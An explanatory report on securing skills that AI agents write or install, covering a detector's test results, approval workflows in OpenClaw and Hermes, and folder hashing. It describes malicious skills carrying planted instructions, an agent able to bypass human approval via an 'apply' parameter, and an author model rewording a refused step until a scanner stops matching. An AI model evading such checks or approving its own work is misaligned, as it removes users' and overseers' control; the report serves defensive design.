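Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on attacks that other researchers had made by inserting harmful instructions into skills. The test had 450 malicious cases (150 skills, each in its original form and in two disguised versions) and 150 harmless ones. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious cases and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It detected 89.3% of another set, which was disguised with a method it was not designed for. It also detected 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, again including disguised versions.

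When the researchers turned off the tracking of marked data, detection of the constructed attacks hardly changed, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%. Tracking therefore mainly helps clear harmless skills. Detection fell to 74.7% without the feature that follows newly written instruction files.

The table compares SkillDetonate, on original, undisguised skills, with Cisco's scanner and with the same agent and model that SkillDetonate runs, just asked whether the skill is malicious. The times are averages over the experiment.

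| Method | Constructed attacks detected | Real malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Asking the model | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |

Cisco's scanner detected more of the real, undisguised malicious skills than the test run did, so a test run is best used alongside a scan of the files. The false-positive rates are less certain than the detection rates. The 2% rate on undisguised skills represents one false alarm among 50 harmless skills from the constructed benchmark. Ordinary deployment or backup skills might cause more false alarms because they legitimately read keys and contact servers.

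SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes and 14,100 tokens per skill. Testing all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' study one at a time would take about 174 days, but testing only the 4,287 suspicious ones would take less than eight. One run per skill is practical for a single user's agent. Ji and colleagues intend the tool to run once, before installation, but an agent that keeps revising its own skills would need a new run after each change.

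### Behaviour that a test never triggers

A test run can detect only what happens during the test. When Ji and colleagues examined the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate had missed, the most common cause was that the agent had read the harmful instruction but not carried it out. In other cases, the skill needed something the sandbox lacked, such as an account, a working key or a server that was still online. A few runs reached the 15-minute time limit. A malicious skill can also try to detect the sandbox and avoid doing anything harmful there.

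The 87% figure also excludes 81 of the 703 real malicious skills originally collected, because the researchers could not reproduce their harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the detection rate would be about 77%.

A test run of the deploy-staging skill could easily end too early. Step 1 tells the agent to run the application's tests and stop if any fail. In a sandbox without the application, those tests would probably fail, and a careful agent would stop before reaching the installer in step 2. The run would then produce no findings. A useful test run would need a copy of the project, a stand-in for the staging server and a machine without the deployment tool, since the agent downloads the installer only if the tool is missing. The report should also list the steps the agent carried out.

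The same problem affects the count of 157 malicious skills. Liu and colleagues gave each suspicious skill several different inputs, but limited each run to 60 seconds. They later reread a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and report that 93.2% of this sample contained triggers that the test had not activated. In an appendix, they call these skills dormant malware. If that label is right and the same rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, bringing the total to about 4% of the collection instead of 0.16%.

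That estimate is doubtful, because a condition in a script is not harmful in itself. The paper also says that most of the 605 skills that showed a warning sign but were not confirmed were harmless tools, such as password managers. The figure of 157 is best read as a minimum count.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a test with SkillDetonate's results on the constructed attacks, 97% detection and 2% false positives, checks 10,000 skills. The share of its alarms that are real depends on the base rate, the share of skills that were malicious to begin with. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate, then:

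precision = *d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The table uses the two marketplace figures as base rates. The 0.16% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious is 16 in 10,000. The 5.2% with high-severity patterns is 520 in 10,000, if all of them are treated as malicious.

| | 16 malicious skills | 520 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged (97%) | 15.5 | 504.4 |
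| Harmless skills flagged (2%) | 199.7 | 189.6 |
| Total alarms | 215.2 | 694.0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 73% |
| Malicious skills missed | 0.5 | 15.6 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but with 16 malicious skills, about 13 of every 14 alarms are false, because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to almost 10,000 harmless skills. With 520, nearly three-quarters of the alarms are real. About one in 20,000 cleared skills would be malicious in the first column, and about one in 600 in the second.

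When malicious skills are rare, the false-positive rate affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the detection rate does. Lowering detection from 97% to the 87% measured on real skills would reduce that share only from 7% to 6.5%. The 2% false-positive rate is based on three false alarms in 150 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.7%. Among the 10,000 skills, about 19% of alarms would be real at the lowest rate and about 3% at the highest.

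An alarm with a 7% chance of being real is still useful, because a reviewer can check about 215 flagged skills instead of all 10,000. Automatically blocking every flagged skill would be a poor response, because it would reject about 200 harmless skills to stop 15 or 16 malicious ones.

A lightweight scan before the test run can raise the share of malicious skills among those tested. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the first scan reduced the collection to 4,287 skills, of which 157 (3.7%) turned out to be malicious. If the test run detected 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, about 65% of its alarms in that smaller group would be real. This estimate optimistically assumes that the test run is just as accurate on harmless skills that already look suspicious. The test run also cannot catch malicious skills that the first scan cleared.

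The base rate is unknown for a skill that the user's own agent wrote, but the skill's history gives some indication. The installation command in deploy-staging came from a web page, so an alarm about it is more likely to be real than the same alarm about a command from the user's own notes.

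## From scan result to active skill

After a scan returns a verdict, someone or something still has to decide whether to put the skill into use, and the agent's software has to enforce that decision. Products handle this step very differently, and OpenClaw alone has used four arrangements since May 2026.

### The states of a draft

Skill Workshop, the part of OpenClaw that manages skills written by its agent, gave each draft a state and restricted how drafts could move between states. The table combines the states from its May and July 2026 versions and adds one state before these, for a draft that the model is still writing.

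| State | Meaning | Who or what moves a draft there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The text is incomplete | The author model |
| Pending | The text is complete and awaits a decision | The author model or a person, by submitting or revising it |
| Quarantined | Something about the draft looks unsafe | The scanner in May; an agent or a person in July |
| Rejected | The draft will not go into use | An agent or a person |
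| Applied | The skill is active | An agent or a person, if the scan finds nothing critical |
| Out of date | The skill that the draft would change has itself changed | The software, automatically |

In the July version, as OpenClaw describes it, only a pending draft could move to another state, so no one could accidentally activate a rejected or quarantined draft. The author had to submit a new draft, which also went through the scan. The scan ran again when a draft was applied, so an earlier clean result was not enough.

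The last state, "stale", keeps an outdated draft from undoing a newer change to the live skill. Suppose deploy-staging is already active, and the agent has drafted a better way to restore the previous version. Before the draft is applied, the user deletes step 2 by hand because of the unseen installer. The draft still contains step 2, so applying it would bring the installer back. When a draft changed an existing skill, OpenClaw stored a hash of the live skill with the draft, and marked the draft stale if the live skill no longer matched that hash.

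The draft can also change after someone has read it. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, each decision applies only to the exact revision reviewed, and a later revision needs a new review. Without that rule, an author model could add a step to the skill after the review and before activation.

### Keeping drafts where the agent cannot load them

If the author model saved its draft among the installed skills, the agent could load it for any matching request before the scan finished or anyone read it.

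In June, OpenClaw explained that it stored a pending draft as PROPOSAL.md instead of SKILL.md, so the agent did not run it. The draft's scripts and reference files stayed with it until someone applied the whole set. Otherwise, in deploy-staging, a new deploy.sh could replace the old one while the approved SKILL.md still called deploy.sh. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, from September, adds that a crash during a save leaves either the complete old draft or the complete new one.

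Hermes can quarantine a skill that is already in its final location without moving the file. A code project may contain its own skills, which Hermes ignores until the user marks the project as trusted. Because these files can change with every update, Hermes scans each project skill before listing it. If the verdict is "dangerous", Hermes hides the skill and refuses to load it by name.

Both methods control what the agent loads as a skill, but not what it can read or write as an ordinary file. OpenClaw's July manual instructed agents not to create or edit drafts through the shell, but an agent that ignored this instruction could write a SKILL.md directly into the active folder. File permissions or a sandbox would prevent this more reliably.

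Reviewing a draft can also expose an agent to instructions planted in it. In OpenClaw's current version, the command `/learn drafts` has the agent read every waiting draft and recommend which to keep. Any planted instruction then enters the agent's context, even though the agent has not loaded the draft as a skill. It would be safer to have a model with no other tools read the drafts.

### OpenClaw from required approval to immediate use

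In May 2026, Skill Workshop was an experimental plugin that users had to turn on. Once it was on, OpenClaw held each new skill until a person approved it. An automatic setting also quarantined drafts with critical findings. OpenClaw recommended that setting only for trusted workspaces whose owner had already looked at the kind of skills the agent proposed.

Versions before 2026.5.6 did not always enforce the approval. According to GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), a security advisory from July 2, an agent submitting a skill could set the "apply" parameter to true, which could override the setting that required approval. OpenClaw's manual describes the intended behaviour, in which such a request still only queues the draft.

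The advisory classes the flaw as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision. The agent supplied the value that decided whether its own work needed human approval, and an agent following an injected instruction could have set it as easily as any other value. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48738 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) had listed the same flaw on June 11 with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while GitLab gives it 5.3. Both scores count as medium, and GitLab's is lower because it rates the attack as harder to carry out. Version 2026.5.6 fixed the flaw.

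A test release on May 31, recorded in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.5.31-beta.1*, introduced the system of separate drafts and let the agent's own tool apply, reject or quarantine them. By July, the agent could do all three without a further prompt by default, though a user could restore the prompt with a setting. The background review was off by default and could only leave a draft pending.

The August release notes list this change as "Remove redundant Skill Workshop approval prompts by default". They do not explain why OpenClaw considered the prompts redundant. The same release turned on automatic learning for new installations, while existing users kept their previous choice.

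By September, the background review could edit the agent's learned skills directly with ordinary file tools. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* states that these edits skipped the scan for drafts and saved no snapshot to restore. Changes made in front of the user, who was more likely to notice them, had more protection. According to OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring*, a skill made with /learn stayed pending, and a repair to a skill during a task went through the scan first.

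The settings were also easy to misread. According to an outside guide to OpenClaw from October, the approval setting affected only drafts, and the background review made no drafts in its default mode. Someone who turned on only the approval setting would still have had unreviewed changes going live. Full review required a second setting, which made the background review write drafts.

A test version published on October 15 removed this approval system and made every change take effect immediately, with an option to undo it. According to the guide, the upgrade tool turned off background learning for anyone who had chosen drafts and archived their waiting drafts without installing them, so the upgrade did not activate anything they hadn't reviewed. Those users might not have noticed that their agent had stopped learning in the background.

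In late November, OpenClaw still applies changes immediately, but it saves the previous version first and refuses any write with a critical finding, including a literal secret. Drafts are again an option for the background review. The table compares the default settings at each stage.

| | Background learning | How a new skill goes live | Scan | Earlier version saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Off until the user enables the plugin | A person approves it | Yes | Not documented |
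| July | Off | The agent or a person applies the draft | Yes | Yes |
| September | On | The background review writes it directly | Not for background edits | Not for background edits |
| Late November | On | The agent or the background review writes it directly | Yes | Yes |

The current option for drafts covers only what the background review writes. So if the user types /learn after the staging deployment, deploy-staging goes live at once even with drafts turned on. The scan might not stop it either, because the rules that OpenClaw published in May would miss the plain-language installer step.

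### Two separate settings in Hermes

Hermes has separate settings for human approval and for scanning the skills its agent writes. Nous Research documents the approval setting, `skills.write_approval`, as off by default. The scanner setting, `skills.guard_agent_created`, was also off by default in the July 2026 code. With both off, a new skill written by the agent becomes active without a scan or human approval.

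When approval is on, Hermes holds every change to a skill, including deletions and changes to supporting files. This applies to changes made in the foreground and by the background review, so Hermes would hold deploy-staging even if the user had asked for it with /learn. Held changes survive a restart. The user can list them, view a full diff against the current version, and approve or reject them one at a time or all at once.

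The scanner works independently of approval. If only approval is on, the reviewer sees the text of the change without any findings pointing to risky lines. If only the scanner is on, a refusal goes back to the agent as an error, and no one has to see the draft. Using both helps with a skill like deploy-staging, because a reviewer may notice the installer step that the rules miss, and the scanner may detect a key that the reviewer overlooks in a long script.

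Hermes places a downloaded skill in a quarantine folder, scans the whole bundle and asks for confirmation before installing it. If the user has installed NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator, Hermes can also run it and print the findings with their file and line before the confirmation. The user can override a block for moderate findings but not one for a dangerous verdict. By default, Hermes takes none of these steps for a skill that the agent wrote itself.

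### What happens after a refusal

When OpenClaw refuses to save a skill, the error message gives the file, the line and the rule. This helps the author model correct an honest mistake without help from the user. For example, if the model copied a key from the session, it can replace the key with a reference to the environment and save the skill again.

The model can also see from the same error which text caused the refusal. It is trying to save the skill, and the scanner's reply is the only sign of whether it has succeeded. It may remove the dangerous step, or it may keep the step and reword it until the rule no longer matches. A model can do the latter without intending to deceive, because it is trying to clear the error while keeping a useful procedure.

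Made-up numbers can illustrate the cumulative effect of repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of passing with the fault still there, and a 60% chance of being refused again. The model stops as soon as a version passes.

| Attempts allowed | Safe skill goes live | Faulty skill goes live | Nothing goes live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
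| 3 | 58.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 0% |

With three attempts, for example, the chance of a faulty skill is 10% + (60% × 10%) + (60% × 60% × 10%) = 19.6%. With no limit, it rises to 25%, two and a half times the chance with a single attempt, even though the scanner is equally accurate on every attempt. However, a limit also stops many good repairs. In practice, the chances would change from one attempt to the next, because each refusal gives the model more information.

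A limit on automatic corrections works better if the draft then goes to a person instead of being discarded. For security refusals, the software could allow one correction and hold the draft for review after a second refusal. OpenClaw has a similar limit when it shortens an overlong skill. A second model call checks for lost or weakened rules and sends any problems back for one repair. If the next check still finds problems, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged.

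Keeping the refused versions would help the reviewer even more, because comparing a refused draft with the accepted one shows whether the dangerous step is gone or only reworded. The final file alone does not show this. OpenClaw's May version kept quarantined drafts with their findings and required a new draft to replace them, so the earlier text stayed available for a time. It removed exact duplicates from the list but counted a reworded attempt as a separate draft.

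The current version refuses the write before creating anything. Its change history records who changed a skill, when and why, but a refused write changes no skill, so it would probably not appear there. A separate log of refusals should hide any secrets that caused them, or the log would contain another copy of those secrets.

A less specific error message would be a weaker remedy. It would make it harder for the author model to adjust its wording to a particular rule, but also to find and remove a real fault. The model could still learn from whether each attempt passed.

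### How well people review drafts

Human approval is useful only if the person examines the draft. No one seems to have published measurements of how often people catch unsafe steps in skills written by agents. The nearest evidence is about prompts where users decide whether a coding agent may run a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares an automatic classifier with developers clicking through such prompts, using Anthropic's own simulated attacks, outside security testers and records of real sessions. The classifier matched or outperformed human approval on each measure. Independent results would be more convincing, because Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default.

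The finding applies only partly to skills. A coding agent can ask about commands many times an hour, and people may stop reading the prompts. Skill drafts are less frequent because most of OpenClaw's background reviews change nothing, so a person who sees two drafts a week can give each one more attention. But a skill is longer than a command, and its effects depend on future tasks that the reviewer has to imagine.

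Careful readers can also disagree about a skill. The two security researchers who labelled skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* disagreed at first about some of them, and an ordinary user who wants to get back to work will probably judge skills less reliably.

The approval prompt can make review harder. In OpenClaw's July version, when a user required approval, the prompt showed the draft's identifier, target skill, description, number of supporting files and text size. For deploy-staging, the user would have seen a sensible sentence about staging deployments and a count of one supporting file. The prompt didn't show the installer step or the shell permission, so the user had to open the draft separately to find them.

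Even that summary was sometimes incomplete, and a fix in the August release restored missing details to the approval cards. If nobody answered the prompt in time, the draft stayed pending, which is the safer result. OpenClaw also told agents not to keep repeating expired requests, because repeated prompts can wear a person down, just as repeated attempts can eventually get a draft past a scanner.

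In September, OpenClaw's screen for comparing an installed skill with its saved version showed changes to the instructions but did not compare the header or supporting files. A reviewer relying on it would have missed a new entry in allowed-tools or a changed line in deploy.sh. Hermes can show the full diff, but it shortens long diffs in chat apps, and Nous Research advises users to read those on the command line or in the stored file.

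A useful review screen would first show what the skill can do, such as run any shell command or use an access key, and then show every changed file. It would place each scan finding beside the line that caused it and link a step to its source, such as the web page with the installation command. A button that approves all waiting drafts is convenient but makes it easy to approve text that nobody has opened.

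### Approval before use or undo afterwards

Approval delays useful changes. GitHub faced a related problem with Copilot's coding agent, whose changes to a project could not trigger automated workflows until a person approved them. The approval offers protection because those workflows may have access to secrets, but it also slows down testing of the agent's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges this delay and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the approval.

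A new skill can often wait, because the agent needs it only when the same kind of task comes up again. Repairs are more urgent: if the agent has discovered that deploy-staging restores the wrong version, holding the correction leaves the faulty step active. People may also neglect the drafts. OpenClaw keeps up to 50 waiting drafts per agent, and at that limit its background reviews save nothing new.

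Immediate use avoids these delays but relies on someone to notice a bad change. When the background review has changed a skill, OpenClaw's web interface shows a notice in the conversation with a button to undo everything the review did. The user can also type "undo" or restore an earlier version from the skill's history. Restoring a version saves the current one first, so a mistaken undo is reversible. If the review created a new skill, the undo archives it.

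However, a user who talks to the agent through a chat app may never see the notice. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send notices like this to chat channels, and it never sends them to Slack. The new skill is usually available on the next turn, so the agent could use it within seconds. The review that wrote the skill runs only after the agent becomes idle, when the user may already have left.

Undo also restores only the skill's files. If deploy-staging has already run a hostile installer, archiving the skill does not remove the installed program or recover a stolen key. Even without an attacker, agents can take unintended actions that restoring files would not reverse. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted a code project's remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster.

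OpenClaw keeps only the ten newest versions of each skill. If a harmful line enters a skill and the agent then makes many small improvements, the last clean version may be gone before anyone finds the problem. A skill that was unsafe from the start has no clean version to restore.

Whether a skill should go live at once or wait for approval depends on how much damage it could do before someone notices. A change to the layout of a weekly summary can reasonably go live at once, because the user will see the result and can reverse it. A skill that runs scripts, uses credentials, deletes data or sends messages should wait for approval. Any later change that gives a harmless skill one of these abilities should also wait.

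Whether a skill should activate automatically also depends on its source. OpenClaw's May manual advised against automatic activation when an agent works with untrusted input, often handles hostile web pages or email, or writes skills for a broad team. It gave the same advice for workspaces with sensitive procedures and for users still adjusting their scanner rules. An operator can apply these criteria to individual skills if the software records what material each one came from.

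Under such a policy, deploy-staging would wait for approval because it contains a script, uses an access key, pre-approves every shell command and includes a step from a web page. The software can detect the first three from the files. It needs the session transcript or a record of the sources to detect the fourth, since the finished skill does not mention the page.

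## Computing a content hash for a whole skill

An approval of deploy-staging covers one version of its two files, and the content hash has to identify that version. SHA-256 takes a single string of bytes, but a folder has file names, subfolders and permissions as well as file contents, and it is easy to make mistakes when combining them into one string.

### What SHA-256 provides

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines SHA-256 in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), whose 2015 edition made no technical changes. SHA-256 accepts any message shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits. It pads the message and splits it into 512-bit blocks. It then starts from a fixed value and mixes in the blocks one after another. The value after the last block is the 256-bit result, or digest.

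Different folders with the same digest must exist, because there are far more possible folders than 256-bit values. The protection lies in the work needed to find them. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, separates three tasks an attacker might attempt:

| Property | What the attacker has to find | Expected work for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision resistance | Any two inputs with the same hash | 2¹²⁸ operations |
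| Second-preimage resistance | A different input with the same hash as a given input | 2²⁰¹ to 2²⁵⁶, depending on the input's length |
| Preimage resistance | An input that produces a given hash | 2²⁵⁶ |

Preimage resistance matters little here, since the contents of an approved skill are usually not secret. Second-preimage resistance protects a skill that an honest author wrote and a user approved. An attacker who wants to replace its deploy.sh has to match a hash that is already fixed. Finding a match is slightly easier for longer inputs. According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, the second-preimage strength in bits is 256 − log₂(*len* ÷ 512), where *len* is the input's length in bits. A one-megabyte file has 2²³ bits, or 2¹⁴ blocks, so its strength is 256 − 14 = 242 bits, far more than an attacker could break.

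Collision resistance matters when the attacker can write both versions. Jacobs and Daemen (2016), in *Computer Security*, illustrate this with a house sale. The buyer, Eve, prepares two contracts with the same hash, one for €300,000 and one for €200,000. A notary signs the first. Eve later produces the second, and the notary's signature is also valid for it.

A person who approves a skill is in the notary's position. The author model writes the draft and can usually edit the skill afterwards, so someone who controls the agent controls both the approved version and any later one. An attacker who plants a line on a web page has much less control, because a collision requires exact bytes and the author model rewrites what it reads. The publisher of a downloaded skill can control the exact bytes, and so can a hostile program that the agent runs. An approval system should therefore rely on the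 collision figure, which is the lowest of the three.

SHA-256 is still suitable for hashing a whole skill. NIST has decided to withdraw Dang's guide, but it has moved the table of strengths to its website, where the collision strength for SHA-256 is unchanged. NIST (2023) also plans to revise the hash standard, mainly to remove SHA-1, an older function with a collision strength below 80 bits. SHA-1 should not be used to identify approved skills.

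AI has recently helped find new attacks in other parts of cryptography. Shukla and Lee report in *Crypto's crisis of faith deepens as AI threatens to crack Bitcoin's code* (December 2026) that US officials see no immediate, widespread threat to existing systems. The main attack described in the article is on lattice cryptography, which uses different mathematics from SHA-256. Still, it is sensible to store the hash function's name with each hash so that a later version of the software can switch to another function.

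### Why the hash of a ZIP archive is unstable

In *Fingerprinting AI Agent Skills*, Salát explains why packing a skill into a ZIP archive and hashing the archive fails. Salát works for the security company Gen Digital, whose skill scanner had to recognise the same skill when it arrived from different sources.

Two ZIP archives of identical files can have different hashes, even if the same person made them a minute apart. The archive stores the files' timestamps, which some tools record to the second and others round to two seconds. Tools also compress files differently and put them in different orders, and some place everything inside an extra top-level folder.

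If an approval depended on the archive's hash, repacking deploy-staging without editing it could make it look like a new skill. This error is safer than the opposite one, since it blocks an approved skill instead of letting in a changed one. But people who often see false alarms may start reapproving skills without reading them. The archive's hash also doesn't detect edits made after unpacking, because the agent loads the unpacked folder, which can change while the archive stays the same.

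### A hash for the folder itself

Salát's solution adapts a method from Git, the version-control system. It lists the contents of the folder, hashes each file, and then hashes the list. The version below follows the same plan, with some changes for a skill that stays on one machine:

1. List every file and subfolder, including hidden ones. Stop with an error if the software cannot read one of them.
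2. Write each path relative to the skill's folder and in one standard form, with forward slashes.
3. Sort the paths by their byte values.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file's exact bytes.
5. For each entry, write a record with its type, the length of its path, the path, the length of the file and the digest.
6. Join the records in order and compute the SHA-256 digest of the result. This is the content hash.

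If the software skipped an unreadable file instead of raising the error in step 1, the hash would not cover that file, and its contents could change without anyone noticing.

Sorting by byte value gives every computer the same order, whereas alphabetical order depends on language settings and on how the software treats capital letters. In deploy-staging, a sort that ignores case puts "scripts" before "SKILL.md", while a sort by byte value puts "SKILL.md" first. Two programs that used different orders would compute different hashes for the same folder.

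With *H* for SHA-256, the list for deploy-staging has three records:

| Type | Path length | Path | File length | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 8 | SKILL.md | *m* | *H*(contents of SKILL.md) |
| Folder | 7 | scripts | 0 | *H*(empty input) |
| Executable file | 17 | scripts/deploy.sh | *n* | *H*(contents of deploy.sh) |

Changing one byte of deploy.sh changes its digest, which changes the list and therefore the content hash. Renaming the file or moving it to another folder changes its path, which also changes the content hash. The hash doesn't cover the installer that step 2 of the skill downloads, because the installer is not in the skill's folder.

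### Why the records need lengths

A simpler method would join each path, a zero byte and the file's contents, and hash the whole stream. The zero byte marks where a path ends, but nothing marks where a file's contents end. Take a folder with two files, a.md containing "X" and b.md containing "Y". Another folder has only one file, a.md, which contains "Xb.md", a zero byte and "Y". With [0] for the zero byte, the streams are:

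```
Two files:  a.md[0]X  +  b.md[0]Y   =  a.md[0]Xb.md[0]Y
One file:   a.md[0]Xb.md[0]Y        =  a.md[0]Xb.md[0]Y
```

SHA-256 receives the same bytes in both cases, so it returns the same hash, and a longer hash would not help. In a skill, text approved as part of one document could later become a separate file, such as a script, without changing the content hash.

Putting the length in front of each path and each file's contents fixes the problem:

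```
Two files:  4 a.md 1 X  4 b.md 1 Y
One file:   4 a.md 7 Xb.md[0]Y
```

The streams now differ after the first path, where one has a 1 and the other has a 7. The spaces are only for readability. In practice, each length takes up a fixed number of bytes, such as eight, so it is clear where the number ends. A program can then read the stream back in only one way, by reading a length, taking that many bytes, and continuing with the next field.

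In the six-step method, the records contain file digests instead of file contents. Every SHA-256 digest has the same length, so the file length isn't needed to separate the records, but it lets a reader see at once that a file has doubled in size.

With this encoding, finding two different folders with the same content hash is as hard as finding a SHA-256 collision, which is two different inputs with the same digest. If two such folders have different lists, the lists themselves are a collision. If the lists are identical, at least one file must have different contents in the two folders but the same digest, which is also a collision.

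Salát's method separates the fields with zero bytes instead of using lengths. This also works, because ordinary file systems do not allow zero bytes in file names and the digests have a fixed length. Software that reads paths directly from an archive should check them for zero bytes.

### File names, permissions, links and line endings

Putting folders into a standard form means ignoring some differences between them. Salát wants to recognise the same skill on every marketplace and operating system, and so ignores more differences than is appropriate when approving a skill on one machine.

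**File names.** Salát converts Windows paths such as lib\helper.py to the form Linux and macOS use, lib/helper.py. Unicode can also represent a letter such as "é" as either one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Salát converts names to the single-character form, known as NFC, because some Mac file systems store the other one.

These conversions can give two separate files the same path. On Linux, a folder can contain two files whose names look identical but use different forms of "é", and a backslash can be an ordinary character in a file name. The software should refuse any folder where two files would end up with the same path. It should also refuse names that differ only in capitalization, because many Windows and Mac systems treat them as the same file. Most skills would lose nothing if the software allowed only plain English letters, digits and a few punctuation marks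 in file names.

**Executable flags.** Linux and macOS use a flag to mark files that a user can run directly as programs. Salát discards this flag along with all other permissions, which makes sense for archives that move between operating systems, since Windows has no such flag. On a single Linux machine, including the flag in the hash is better, as the table for deploy-staging does. A reviewer would want to know if a file approved as data had become executable, even though the change may not give the skill any new power, since an agent can often run a script without the flag by passing it to the shell. However, including the flag causes a false mismatch when someone copies the skill to a system that drops it.

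If the software hashes only a symbolic link's target path, the hash misses changes to the target's contents. If it follows the link, any ordinary edit to the target cancels the approval. The simplest rule is to refuse all links, as SkillSpector does. Software that must allow links inside the folder should give them their own type in the list. Otherwise, a link could have the same record as a text file containing its target path.

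**Line endings.** Windows traditionally ends each line of text with two bytes, and Linux and macOS with one. Git can convert between them when it copies a project to a new machine, so the same SKILL.md may have different bytes there. Salát hashes each file's raw content, which is also the right choice for approvals, because the extra byte can stop a shell script from working, and converting line endings before hashing could give two different data files the same hash. To keep the hashes consistent, a team that shares skills can tell Git to use one kind of line ending everywhere.

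A skill folder can contain files that nobody meant to add, such as the hidden .DS_Store file that macOS may create when someone opens the folder. Salát includes such files in the hash, because a list of names to ignore would need constant upkeep and could hide unwanted content. The resulting false alarms are annoying, but an agent can read a file called .DS_Store like any other. Rather than ignore such a file, the software could offer to delete it and recompute the hash.

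Salát does exclude one file, skill.sig, which holds a digital signature of the hash, because a file can't contain a signature of a hash that depends on that file. Someone could therefore put other text in skill.sig without changing the hash, so the software should check that the file contains only a valid signature, and keep the agent from reading it. Storing the approval outside the skill's folder avoids the problem.

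### Shortened hashes

A full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, which is awkward to display, so software sometimes keeps only the first part. Dang allows this, but a shorter hash is weaker, especially against an attacker who controls both versions.

Suppose the attacker prepares *k* harmless versions of a skill and *k* harmful ones, with small differences between them. This makes *k* × *k* pairs of one harmless and one harmful version. If the hash has *n* bits, each pair has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching. A match becomes likely once the number of pairs reaches about 2ⁿ, which requires *k* to be about 2^(*n*/2). Halving the length of the hash therefore reduces the work to its square root, for example from about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit hash to about 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit one.

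| Bits kept | Characters | Trials to find a colliding pair | Trials to match one fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | about 2¹⁶ (65,536) | about 2³² |
| 64 | 16 | about 2³² (4.3 billion) | about 2⁶⁴ |
| 128 | 32 | about 2⁶⁴ | about 2¹²⁸ |
| 256 | 64 | about 2¹²⁸ | up to 2²⁵⁶ |

A computer that tries ten million versions a second would need about seven minutes for 2³² trials and about 58,000 years for 2⁶⁴. A 64-bit hash therefore protects reasonably well against a stranger who has to match someone else's skill, but only weakly against the skill's own author. It also detects accidental changes well, since a random edit has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of leaving the hash unchanged.

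Under Dang's rule, a shortened hash must have at least twice as many bits as the required collision strength. For a strength of 112 bits, which the guide uses as an example for digital signatures, the software must keep at least 224 bits. That removes only eight of the 64 characters, so a stored approval may as well keep the whole hash. A screen can show a shorter form as long as the software compares the full values.

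Dang also describes randomised hashing, a defence for cases where one party prepares a message and another signs it. The signer adds a fresh random value before computing the hash, so the preparer cannot search for a colliding pair in advance. Approval software could do the same and store the random value with the hash. This would mainly help a system that has to use short hashes, because finding a collision for a full 256-bit hash is already impractical.

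Two programs may also compute or shorten a hash differently, and Dang warns that attackers can exploit such confusion. The text that Salát's method signs therefore begins with a version number and the name of the hash function, followed by the hash. If the rules for file names change later, the version number will still identify the rules that produced an older value.

### Folder hashes, manifests and hash trees

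The final content hash shows an auditor whether the folder has changed, but not what changed. If the agent corrects step 4 of deploy-staging, the new hash will look unrelated to the old one, just as it would if the agent had replaced every file.

A manifest is the full saved list of records from step 5. An auditor can compare the old and new manifests to see, for example, that SKILL.md changed and deploy.sh did not. The comparison also shows which files are new, missing or newly executable. If a digest disappears from one path and appears at another, someone has probably moved or renamed the file.

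The manifest needs protection too, because a person or program that can change deploy.sh may also be able to change its line in the manifest. The content hash is a hash of the manifest, so it protects the manifest if the software stores the hash somewhere safer. An auditor first checks the manifest against the content hash and then checks the files against the manifest.

Salát suggests further uses for the file hashes. A scanner can recognise a known malicious file inside a skill it has never seen, although this is less useful for a script that an agent has just written. When a skill changes, the scanner can reuse its earlier results for the unchanged files, which saves money if a language model does the analysis. Reusing results is safe only for checks that look at each file separately. A new SKILL.md could tell the agent to run the same deploy.sh against the live site instead of the staging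 server, so a review of the whole skill would have to consider both files again.

A hash tree arranges the hashes in levels. In Git's version, each folder has a hash computed from the names and hashes of the files and subfolders directly inside it, and the top hash covers everything. An auditor comparing two versions starts at the top and opens only the subfolders whose hashes differ. Salát's method borrows Git's style of record but puts all the full paths in one flat list, so it produces a manifest rather than a hash tree.

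Other hash trees combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. An auditor can then confirm that a single file belongs to the approved version using only the file's record, the top hash and one neighbouring hash from each level. For 1,024 files, that is ten neighbouring hashes, compared with a manifest of 1,024 lines. The input for each combined hash needs a label that distinguishes it from a file's record, or the tree could have the same kind of ambiguity as the a.md example.

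| Stored record | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash alone | Whether anything in the folder changed | The whole folder |
| Manifest and content hash | Which files changed, and whether one particular file is the approved one | The manifest and the files to be checked |
| Hash tree | Which subfolders and files changed, and whether one file belongs to the approved version | The hashes along the path to that file, and the file |

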